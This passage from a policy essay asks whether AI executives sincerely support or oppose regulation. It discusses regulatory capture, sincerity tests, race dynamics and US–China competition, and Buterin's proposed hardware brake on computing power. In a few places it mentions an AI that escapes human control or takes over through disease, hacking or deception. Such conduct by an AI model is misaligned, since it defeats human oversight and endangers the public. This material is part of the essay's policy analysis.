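A larger, more recent collection of cases gives a similar picture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 articles published around four political events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fitted its patterns of corporate capture. Among the most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and attempts to evade existing law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes central AI regulation,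 concedes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. The concession is more credible because it weakens one of the usual arguments for the paper's own conclusion.

Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and the remark about commercialisation holds only until a company has a profitable position to defend. Birhane and colleagues could count only what journalists had noticed. Still, both studies suggest that captured AI policy would more often mean too little regulation than too much.

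Accusations of capture can also be strategic. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make them, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. In this tactic, which a post on the forum LessWrong calls *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an industry warns that it would capture any regulator, and so persuades people who distrust big companies to leave them unregulated. The warning may be true, but it deserves the same scrutiny as a founder's request for a licence, since either could save the speaker money.

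### Five tests

The marketing theory does not explain the industry as a whole, but it could still be true of one founder. These five questions help to judge an individual case, though each can mislead.

1. **Does the reason apply to rivals and to the speaker alike?** If a founder says that a competitor's model needs a licence because it could help someone make a biological weapon, he should accept a licence for his own model when it has the same ability. The weakness is that an even-handed rule can have uneven effects. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana halved the load that trucks could carry if they served two or more railway stations. The limit applied to every truck owner, and it helped the railways. Some differences between companies are also real: a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot take it back, while one that keeps control can.

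2. **Does it bind the speaker?** We should ask whether his own company would have to do anything differently. A rule may bind him only to what he already does, or bind him on paper while nobody enforces it. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had sometimes broken existing rules for ten years because regulators did not understand what was happening. The question also says little about academics and retired executives, who have no company for a rule to bind.

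3. **Does it cost the speaker something?** People who don't mean what they say are less willing to pay for saying it, so a costly position is better evidence of sincerity. But what matters is the cost relative to competitors. A founder who accepts a $10 million audit that would ruin a smaller company has made a good investment. A public sacrifice can also buy a reputation that attracts customers and staff. And a cheap rule may simply be a good one, so a founder who supports it has done nothing suspicious.

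4. **Does it survive a change of government or market position?** This comes closest to the definition of a principled position, because the speaker's interests really do change and we can see what he does. The difficulty is that people also change their minds for good reasons. Amodei's explanation for his move to binding rules, that the risks had become clearer, is what a sincere person would say, and a strategic one too. A change of government may itself be a good reason to trust a regulator more or less. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* cites the revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that a government's goals may not match the goals of safety. And a founder whose company has always led the market may look consistent only because his interests have never changed.

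5. **Does it name a specific rule the speaker would accept?** Someone can say that he favours regulation and then object to the details of every bill, and he never has to live under any of them. Asking for a specific rule makes this harder. He can still name one that has no chance of passing, or a weak one that would use up the demand for anything stronger. The question is also unfair to somebody who honestly thinks that every available rule would do more harm than good. He will fail it and may be completely sincere.

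We shouldn't simply add up the answers, because a rule that doesn't bind a founder will rarely require him to give anything up, so failing both tests is hardly worse than failing one. Passing a test is also weaker evidence of principle if a strategic person could easily have passed it.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that we start with even odds that a leader who says he wants AI regulated is sincere. He then makes a vague public call for regulation. A sincere leader would do this with probability 0.9. A strategic leader would do it with probability 0.8, because the call costs nothing and sounds responsible. From even odds, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that he is sincere:

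0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%

We learn almost nothing from the vague call. Now suppose he supports a specific bill that would cost his company money. A sincere leader has only a 0.5 probability of doing this, since he may think the bill is badly written. A strategic leader has a 0.1 probability, so the probability that he is sincere is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. Supporting the bill is much stronger evidence of sincerity than making the vague call, even though a sincere leader is less likely to do it.

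The same method works for other behaviour:

| What the leader does | Probability if sincere | Probability if strategic | Belief that he is sincere, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a vague call for regulation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Supports a specific bill that is costly to his company | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Supports a specific bill that costs his rivals more | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |
| Does not support the costly bill | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |

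The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. Endorsing the costly bill multiplies the odds that a leader is sincere by five, while a vague call multiplies them by 1.125. It would take fourteen vague calls to match one costly endorsement, if each call were fresh evidence, but fourteen versions of the same speech provide closer to one call's worth. If the bill costs a leader's rivals more than it costs him, he also has a strategic reason to support it, and his endorsement loses most of its value as evidence of sincerity.

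The result also depends on the starting belief. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader is sincere should raise that to only 56% after the costly endorsement, so two reasonable people can see the same event and still disagree. The calculation also treats every leader as either sincere or strategic, though many probably have mixed motives.

A leader's failure to support one costly bill is fairly weak evidence that he is insincere, because a sincere leader would also fail to support it half the time. If he fails to support three such bills, and their faults are unrelated, the probability that he is sincere falls from 50% to about 15%.

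## Is distrust of the state a sound reason to resist rules?

Distrust of the state is a good reason to resist the heaviest AI rules but not light ones. People who take the danger of AI seriously and still oppose regulation tend to argue that officials know too little to write good rules, that special interests will take over any regulator, or that a state strong enough to control AI could become a permanent tyranny. Leaders can make these arguments sincerely or strategically, so we should ask only whether the arguments are right.

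Technology leaders who fear an AI catastrophe need a stronger argument than usual to oppose regulation. A critic of taxi licensing only has to show that licences cost passengers more than they are worth. But a founder who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction has to show that a rule would barely reduce that danger, or would create another of similar size.

### Do officials know enough?

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the plainest version of the first argument in April 2023. He said that a government response "would be clumsy" because very few officials understood AI, and that he preferred "letting the industry try to get its act together", according to Fortune (2023).

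He went further on American television the following month. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* quotes him as saying, "There's no one in the government who could get it right." Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023) reports his view that nobody outside the industry knew enough to say where the limits on AI should be. He said early regulation is "always written in a restrictive way", and he wanted the main companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom.

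Schmidt said this even though he saw risks in AI. He told ABC that when a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", as Straight Arrow News' *Google’s former CEO Eric Schmidt warns of rapid AI innovation, urges caution* reports. But he did not explain in 2023 why competing companies would agree to unplug anything.

The history of AI rules supports his worry better than his own remarks do. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) discusses SB 1047, the Californian safety bill, which would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the governor's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was nearly as good as the best available, with a reported training cost of $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run and so understates the cost of development, but the model would still have fallen below the bill's threshold.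 Costs were also shifting from training models to running them, and the threshold counted only training costs. Buterin, who had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open-source developers, concluded that it fitted the technology of its day too closely.

Dean Ball, a policy scholar at the free-market Mercatus Center, describes the same problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Lawmakers wrote several thresholds before "reasoning" models existed. These models gain much of their ability from a later stage of training, so the thresholds would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that only the largest companies cross today will also cover small firms that can't afford to comply.

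Governments also have trouble keeping experts. Schmidt recalled asking a senior military leader why he couldn't get 50 people to work on known software problems. The leader said he had tried, but "they were appropriated away from me", according to The Record. Ball points to the American office that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress support the controls, but Congress has not given the office enough money to enforce them properly, and its computer systems are outdated.

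Governments can fix most of these weaknesses by hiring people and paying them properly. Schmidt was describing who worked in government in early 2023. By 2025 Ball, who opposes a central regulator, acknowledged that the British and American AI safety institutes had "staffed themselves ably" by most accounts, despite public pay scales. He therefore left recruitment off his list of problems specific to government.

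States also regulate other technologies that few legislators understand. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, credits the recovery of the ozone layer to the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement on chemicals that destroy it. He also thinks the American drug regulator delays useful medicines far too often, but he attributes this to its incentives, since officials get blamed when a drug kills twenty people and get little blame when delay kills thousands. That is a reason to expect a competent AI regulator to be too cautious, which should worry a founder who fears extinction much less than one who doesn't.

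Schmidt himself has given reasons to doubt that industry should work alone. In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, he retells Henry Kissinger's account of how physicists developed the idea of nuclear deterrence with historians, economists and other social scientists. Schmidt wanted the same collaboration for AI "before something bad happens". MIT Sloan reports that he also asked how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to agree on a list of rules. This is a good objection to the agreement among companies that he recommended on television.

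He argues that companies know more than officials and should therefore set the limits. The premise is true, but the conclusion would follow only if companies also had good enough reasons to set the limits in the right place. A developer may know exactly how dangerous its model is and release it anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

The argument also assumes that early mistakes are hard to undo. Sometimes they are, since agencies and the firms that have paid to comply can come to defend a bad rule. But President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used a threshold of the kind that Ball criticises, lasted only until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute would have lasted longer, though Congress can include an expiry date. Unlike extinction, a bad law can be reversed, although it may waste money for years first.

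Waiting still makes sense if we will learn something useful before the danger arrives. Amodei gave this reason for wanting disclosure laws before detailed ones. It's a good reason, but it counts against Schmidt's conclusion. If officials know too little, they need all the more a law that makes companies publish their test results and report serious accidents. Such a law doesn't require officials to decide what a safe model looks like.

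Government ignorance is a sound objection to a statute full of technical details, especially one that fixes a number for years. It is a weak objection to disclosure rules or to tests that hired experts can revise, and it gives almost no support to leaving the companies unregulated.

### Will special interests take over the regulator?

Ball's main argument against a central regulator would apply even if every official were an expert. He is not a founder, and he doesn't share the strongest fears about AI; he subtitled a 2026 essay "Why I am Not a Doomer". But he accepts that frontier developers' practices pose unique risks to society, and a founder who fears catastrophe could use his argument largely unchanged.

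Ball uses the approach of public choice economists, who treat regulators, lobbyists and politicians as people with their own incentives and ask what a rule is likely to achieve, whatever it was meant to do. The best-known danger, described by Stigler, is that an industry will capture its regulator. Ball worries more about the influence of groups outside the AI industry. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers, media companies and many others, and some of these groups have lobbies that are among the most powerful in America.

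If Congress created one agency with general authority over frontier AI, lawyers, doctors and media companies would have a single place to apply pressure. Lawyers might ask the agency to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice from an AI system. Doctors could ask for the same in medicine, and media companies could ask for limits on summarising the news. Each request would sound like consumer protection but would make AI less useful to people who can't afford a professional. Ball cites a bill in the Nevada senate as a real example of such a review requirement.

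Ball adds that the choice between a profession's income and the public's access to cheap advice is political, and that elected legislators should make it openly. An agency that seems purely technical lets them avoid the decision. He also asks why people who value competition everywhere else assume that regulation must be a government monopoly, and he proposes competing private bodies that the government would authorise.

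His argument is persuasive about a general-purpose agency but applies much less to a narrow one. If an agency can act only when a model could help to cause a pandemic, break into critical computer systems or escape human control, lobbyists for lawyers can't get it to restrict a model for giving bad legal advice. Amodei's proposal is narrow in this way, since the government could block a release only over four listed risks.

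A narrow mandate may not stay narrow, because giving an existing agency another task is easier than creating a new agency, and interest groups know this. But if the statute lists the agency's powers, each addition needs a new vote in the legislature, where Ball wants these disputes to take place.

Ball's concern also differs from that of founders who fear catastrophe. He worries that special interests will slow the development and spread of AI. If AI is safe, that delay would make people wait longer for better medicine and cheaper services. But a founder who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe has less reason to mind a delay, and might even welcome one. Such a founder should worry instead that lobbying would fill the agency's time with disputes about professional licences while dangerous training runs went unexamined.

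The same interests also put pressure on companies that regulate themselves. A laboratory has investors who want growth, large customers in banking and medicine, and staff whose shares are worth more if the next model ships. A public agency faces all this pressure through lobbyists, but unlike a company's safety committee, it usually has to publish its rules, give reasons for them and defend them in court. Voters can also replace the politicians who oversee it.

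Buterin's comments on OpenAI show how weak private checks can be. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which was supposed to put the mission above profit, tried to dismiss Altman. In Buterin's account, the board acted on secret information and gave no details, and employees threatened to resign in large numbers until it backed down. He called the structure "an abject failure" and blamed the concentration of power in a small, unaccountable board. Whether or not the board was right about Altman, the people it was meant to restrain, and those who depended on them financially, overruled it within days.

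Ball accepts that these pressures are likely to affect AI "no matter what regulatory approach we pursue", though he thinks they are worse under a central regulator of a general-purpose technology. His argument therefore supports narrow regulatory powers, and perhaps more than one regulator, but it doesn't show that having no binding rules would reduce the influence of special interests.

One of his practical objections supports keeping some distance from government. Developers need to tell each other about dangerous flaws, but they fear antitrust cases if they share information directly, and they may withhold it from an official who could use it against them. A neutral private body might hear about problems sooner. It could operate alongside a law requiring companies to report the worst incidents, which some will not disclose voluntarily to anyone.

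### Could a state that controls AI become a permanent tyranny?

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, stated this fear starkly in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. He said that people's default answer to existential risks is a single world government. He suggested that such a government would have to control all the world's computers to address the risk from AI. In religious terms, he described a choice between Armageddon, the destruction of the world, and the Antichrist, a ruler who gains power over everyone by promising to prevent Armageddon.

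Thiel is right that a strict worldwide ban could require intrusive enforcement, as Altman and his co-founders warned in 2023. A government with that much power could be very hard to remove, and if it lasted for centuries it might be nearly as bad as extinction.

But most of the rules that governments consider lie between Thiel's two alternatives. A California law that makes developers publish their safety plans is far from world government. Thiel could reply that each rule makes the next one easier, until only a world authority would satisfy the people who fear catastrophe. That can happen, but he would need to explain why it will. The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample, because governments restricted a dangerous class of products around the world without forming a world government.

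Buterin makes the more careful case, because he takes both dangers seriously. He wrote in 2023 that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors. He also thinks AI could remove two old limits on tyranny. The rulers of large empires couldn't watch everybody, so their opponents had somewhere to hide and regroup. Rulers also needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refused orders. With AI to watch the population and robots to fight, a small elite could perhaps hold a country forever.

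He therefore worries that licensing schemes, which leave fewer people in charge of AI, could lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of "permanent lock-in to centralized totalitarianism". He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everybody or let a single company, government or multinational body have it ten years early. A majority chose delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them.

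Distrust of concentrated power doesn't automatically lead to less regulation. People who distrust every possible monopolist may prefer a stricter rule that applies to everyone over a licence that favours a few. Buterin asked whether, for this reason, a ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing. We can learn little from his polls about what most people want, because his followers are not a fair sample of the public.

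Buterin also doubts that a free market in AI would protect liberty. Some libertarians hope that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check. Ethereum's developers have tried to maintain that kind of balance among the programs that run their network, and it took deliberate effort to bring the leading program's share down from above 70% to under 45%. Buterin fears that the strongest AI system could improve itself and get so far ahead that nothing could restore the balance.

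His preferred answer is "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without relying on a central authority. His examples include air filters and rapid vaccines against engineered diseases, more secure software against hacking, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. These would make it harder for an AI to take over through disease, hacking or deception, and people would have cleaner air and safer computers even if no AI ever tried.

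The weak point of Buterin's plan is how long it could take. Critics in the AI safety community told him it might work over fifty years, but they expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. He called this the most compelling objection to his essay, and in January 2025 he described the binding rules he would support if the critics were right.

Buterin remained wary of regulation, partly because of the trouble with thresholds and partly because of the military. He thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that governments will exempt them from any safety law by default. This exemption is a serious gap in most proposals, but a civilian safety law could still be useful against companies even if it is incomplete.

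His first choice was liability. He would put much of it on users, since they decide what an AI system does, and some on companies with the money to pay. He also suggested making the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks liable for the damage, which would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a reason to improve their security in advance. That partly answers the objection that courts act too late, because lawsuits over small incidents could strengthen defences against a large one. But the rule could be harsh on a small clinic with no realistic chance against a very capable attacker.

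If he became convinced that liability was too weak, Buterin would accept an emergency brake on computing power. Its purpose would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, so that people had time to prepare. One version would work like this:

1. Manufacturers build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, but not into consumer devices.
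2. The hardware keeps running only if it receives three digital signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies can't keep one company's computers running while they switch off another's.
4. If any of the three bodies refuses to sign, all the hardware stops.

Officials could not use this design to punish a critic or reward a friend, because they would have to stop everybody. They would also find it hard to exempt an army whose computers used the same chips. A state that made its own chips could leave the lock out, however, and inspectors would have to catch it. But because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could threaten to shut down the world's AI systems unless it got what it wanted. Buterin regards both liability and the brake as temporary,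 because he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what only a supercomputer can do now.

Buterin fears tyranny, but he accepts an international power to halt AI, provided that nobody can use it selectively. Such a power would be more restrictive than anything Californian lawmakers proposed in SB 1047. People who cite his fear as a reason to have no rules leave out his support for this power.

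His later statements fit this pattern. According to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he defended the movement against data centres in November 2026, after local voters in ten American states had decided 41 ballot measures on them. He argued that slower growth in computing power would delay AI by only a year or two, delay science by much less, and leave more time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. Local votes suit his outlook because they restrain AI companies without giving a national agency control over them.

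Buterin is just as suspicious of private power. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his criticism of a plan in which one supposedly safe laboratory would take a decisive lead, halt its rivals around the world and share the benefits later. He argued that if several laboratories tried this, each would see the others as a threat. He wanted public access to models, widely spread defences and oversight across borders. Public access is also risky because developers can't recall a published model.

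People who favour strong regulation also warn of lasting tyranny. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a strict regulatory regime shared by the United States and China. The proposal is meant to avert a race that either ends the world or dooms it to "permanent techno-oligarchy". If a few companies could gain that much power without regulation, tyranny is a risk with or without a rule, and it should count against the rule only to the extent that the rule makes it more likely.

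### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Recent events have given AI leaders a concrete reason to fear political pressure. In early 2026 the US Defense Department objected to Anthropic's rules barring the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened either to compel the company to cooperate or to label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in the newsletter *AI #157* that both options could endanger the American republic.

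In *2023*, his essay with the "not a doomer" subtitle, Ball wrote of drawing "a firm line in the sand" against some of the government's actions towards the AI industry. He said those actions confirmed fears he had first considered seriously three years earlier. But he and Mowshowitz are commentators, and neither runs an AI company.

Amodei, the founder with the most direct reason to turn against regulation, was still asking for binding law months after the dispute. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier set out five things that AI legislation should include. The dispute may have strengthened his interest in protections against political abuse, but he could have wanted them anyway.

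The episode is good evidence that officials will pressure an AI company when they want something from it. It is weaker evidence against safety laws, because the department used powers it already had as a customer and as the body responsible for defence. The United States had no AI safety regulator, and the lack of one did not protect Anthropic. A well-written law might help such a company if it specified the grounds on which officials could interfere and let a court block interference on any other grounds.

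### What a minimal state may forbid

Some founders may object to regulation on principle because they think the state should do very little. The best-known philosophical defence of this view is Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argued that a legitimate state can protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but that it violates their rights if it does much more. Even this theory is compatible with rules on dangerous AI.

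Nozick saw that risk was a hard problem for anyone who starts from individual rights. If I punch you, I violate your rights, but it is less clear whether I violate them by doing something that has one chance in a thousand of killing you. A state that banned every such act would have to ban driving. But if it allowed them all on condition that people paid for any harm, I could force you to play Russian roulette as long as my insurance covered the harm.

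He gave several reasons why payment afterwards isn't always enough. The person who creates the risk may not be able to afford the damages. Some injuries, such as death, leave nobody to compensate. And if everyone knows that others are allowed to endanger them as long as they pay for any injuries, people will live in fear, including the many who are never injured and so receive no money.

Nozick therefore allowed the state to prohibit some risky acts before they cause harm. He added that people who gain safety from a ban must sometimes compensate those it disadvantages. If the state forbids a man with epilepsy to drive, for example, he loses something most people rely on, so the people made safer owe him compensation, perhaps the cost of taxis. They owe nothing to someone who is forbidden to play Russian roulette with strangers.

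Training a frontier model differs from Russian roulette because it is useful work, but only a handful of companies do it, and it isn't part of ordinary life. The people it might kill have not agreed to the risk, and after an extinction no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Nozick's reasons for intervening before harm occurs all apply unusually strongly here. A libertarian founder who believes his own estimate of the danger can accept a narrow rule against imposing that danger on others without giving up his principles.

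Ball seems to agree about the principle. He cites Nozick, John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek for the claim that free societies have "a legitimate interest in constraining the possibilities for catastrophic misuse" of new technologies.

Nozick did not say how likely a harm must be before the state can forbid the act, and he thought the natural rights tradition gave little guidance. So we can't use his theory to decide whether a 1% risk of extinction justifies a licence. His theory also doesn't support broad supervision of AI for other purposes, such as protecting jobs. And even if a state is entitled to make a rule, it may make a bad one, so the practical arguments still matter.

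### How much political risk is a rule worth?

To compare the danger from AI with the danger from the state, suppose there is a 10% chance of AI catastrophe without regulation. A proposed rule would halve this to 5% but add some chance of permanent tyranny, which we count as equally bad. The rule removes 5 percentage points of AI risk, so it is worth having if it adds less than 5 points of political risk. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

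If the rule removes only a tenth of the danger, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and the most political risk we should accept is 1 point. In general, the limit is the original risk multiplied by the share of it that the rule removes:

| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Limit if the rule removes half | Limit if it removes a tenth | Limit if it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
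| 20% | 10 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| 2% | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.02 points |

The objections about ignorance and special interests mostly concern how much danger a rule removes, while the fear of tyranny concerns how much it adds. A badly aimed threshold might remove a hundredth of the risk where a good one would remove a tenth, and a distracted agency might remove almost none. There is some tension between the two kinds of objection, because an agency too clumsy to test a model seems unlikely to become a global tyranny. But holding both against the same rule isn't absurd, since a state can be bad at protecting people and still good at coercing them.

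A founder might put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% and still oppose a law that would make him publish his safety tests. If he thinks the law would remove even a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points, his fear of tyranny justifies his opposition only if the law adds at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent dictatorship. It is hard to see how a duty to publish documents would lead to dictatorship. He may have other objections, such as the cost of compliance, but they matter far less than extinction.

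A world authority that monitored every large computer, by contrast, might remove nine-tenths of the danger, which gives a limit of 9 points. A reasonable person could think such an authority had more than a 9% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, and Thiel presumably does. Licensing and powers to halt development fall in between, and people who agree about the danger from AI can still disagree about them.

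The answer also depends on how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. If a lasting tyranny is only half as bad, perhaps because people might one day overthrow it, the limits in the table double. If living under it would be worse than not existing, the limits shrink. We should also count the tyranny that could arise without the rule. Suppose unregulated AI has a 4% chance of giving one company or government lasting control, and a rule would lower this to 3%. Fear of tyranny is then a reason to support the rule.

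These estimates are too imprecise to settle a close case. But a founder who dislikes a bill because officials might abuse it can often ask for changes that make abuse less likely, such as an expiry date, a right to appeal to a court, or a short list of risks the agency can act on. If he would still oppose the bill with those changes, he should be able to say what abuse he still expects and roughly how likely he thinks it is.

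## Does competition justify resisting rules?

Competition gives a company a good reason not to slow down alone, but it is a poor reason to oppose a rule that would slow its rivals too. The question is harder when a rival is abroad and the rule would not apply to it.

AI leaders can make the competition argument even if they trust officials completely. In the version about companies, if a careful developer slows down, a careless one takes the lead and the dangerous model gets built anyway. In July 2026 senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a signed statement, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, The Business Times reported, so a leading company could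 lose its lead after even a short delay.

In the argument about countries, a country that regulates its developers gives the lead to a rival, usually China. Abiri (2025) collects many examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In March 2025 OpenAI told the federal government that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google made a similar case for pre-emption, a national law that would bar US states from making their own rules for frontier models.

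Technology executives used the China argument years before ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American work in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

### Should people who fear AI build it?

Competition also helps explain why people who fear AI have founded companies to build it. They reason that if somebody will develop the technology anyway, it is better for careful people to do it first.

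In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work better than people) before OpenAI does. The legal paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the pledge as a precedent for cooperation. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and people who fear AI catastrophe have not agreed on whom to assist. Amodei, for example, left OpenAI and co-founded a competitor.

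Anthropic describes itself as "an AI safety lab that is also an AI lab". Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, summarises the reasoning: a laboratory that cares about safety must compete commercially at the frontier, or laboratories that care less will set the standard. A leading laboratory can also publish its safety practices for others to copy and more easily hire good safety researchers.

One objection is that even a careful new company adds to the competition. Anthropic's founders meant to pull rivals towards safer behaviour, but one blogger, Dubach, now considers it the frontier developer that is scaling up its models most aggressively and the one most likely to build the dangerous AI it warns about. Whether Anthropic has made AI safer depends on what other developers would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

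Even if the argument for joining the AI race is right, it doesn't justify opposing rules on how AI is built. A careful developer already pays for safety work that a careless one skips. A rule requiring both to pay for it would remove the careless developer's advantage, so a founder who joined the race to make it safer should usually want such a rule.

### A game with two companies

A simple game shows why the argument works for one company but not for all of them. Two developers each choose whether to hold back for safety or race. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

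| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

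Now the government imposes a penalty of 2 for racing. Racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth 0 instead of 2. Holding back is now the better choice whatever the other company does, so both hold back and end up with 3. The penalty leaves both companies better off, even though it stops each from doing what it would otherwise have chosen.

But a company may not get caught. Racing gains it 1 point in either case, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1 to deter it. With a penalty of 2, the regulator has to catch racing more than half the time. If it catches only a quarter of cases, the penalty has to be more than 4. With a weak inspectorate, racing can therefore remain each company's best choice.

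The companies might also restrain themselves, even without a penalty for racing, if they play the game repeatedly. Each could hold back as long as the other does, then race in every later round if the other cheats. With these payoffs, that works if each company thinks there is at least an even chance of another round. But this strategy suits AI poorly, because a company that expects the winner to pull permanently ahead will treat the current round as the last one.

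One could also dispute the payoffs. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, Zuckerberg argued in September 2026 that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product. His argument holds for faults that customers notice, but much less for a model that works well for its users until it escapes control.

A founder who fears extinction should not value racing alone at 4. If he thinks his own hurried model might kill everyone, winning might be worth only 2.5 to him. He would then prefer to hold back as long as he could be sure his rival was holding back too. Two such founders would need a reliable way to check on each other, such as outside evaluators in both companies, but they would not need a penalty. So a founder who says he would gladly slow down if others did has a particularly weak reason to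 resist inspection.

### What a foreign rival changes

The penalty applies only to companies within the government's reach. Suppose a Chinese developer keeps racing while the two American companies hold back. Its gains would reduce the value of their mutual restraint below 3, but the rule would still be worth having unless that value fell below 2, which is what the companies would get by racing each other.

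Whether foreign competition justifies resisting a domestic rule depends on how much ground the country would lose by adopting it and how bad that loss would be. A requirement to publish safety tests would occupy a few staff and take hardly any time, so competition with China is a weak reason to oppose it, though a much stronger reason to oppose a long halt.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American models had six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The United States also had about 16 times as much AI computing power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, estimated that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

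Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months, but a permanent slowdown would keep shrinking the lead. If American developers worked at four-fifths of their normal speed and Chinese developers did not slow down, the lead would disappear after about 32 months. If American developers worked at half speed, it would disappear after 13 months.

Those figures are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers would slow down too. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from leaks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind American developers instead of six or seven.

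The effect of a slowdown then depends on its design. If American laboratories hold each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese developers also wait six months to learn from it, and the real gap may not shrink. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead. But each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so even a large cut would reduce the lead less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone and stay ahead. No country has tried such a policy, and the forecast would be wrong if Chinese spies could steal the models that American laboratories were holding back.

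American leaders have not said how large an AI lead would be enough for the country to slow down. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that they should make the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be and getting no clear answer. Without a number, any lead can seem too small to justify slowing down. Some ways to enlarge the lead, such as using AI to speed up AI research, would also increase the danger that slowing down is meant to reduce.

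Some leaders who invoke China support more government intervention. In November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI supported three bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. If the controls work, they lengthen the US lead and reduce the competitive risk of domestic safety rules. They also cost Nvidia more than they cost Anthropic or OpenAI, so supporting them is weak evidence of sincerity.

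### Does lighter regulation bring an advantage?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that giving up safety rules to win the AI race does not help a country win it. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if three assumptions are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer on balance.

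He cites the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. He thinks leads disappear quickly because costs fall, researchers change jobs and many companies publish their models.

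The figures exaggerate the convergence, since two models near full marks on a test will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work. Measured in time, the gap was still more than six months in late 2026. But Abiri is right that nobody had made a lead permanent.

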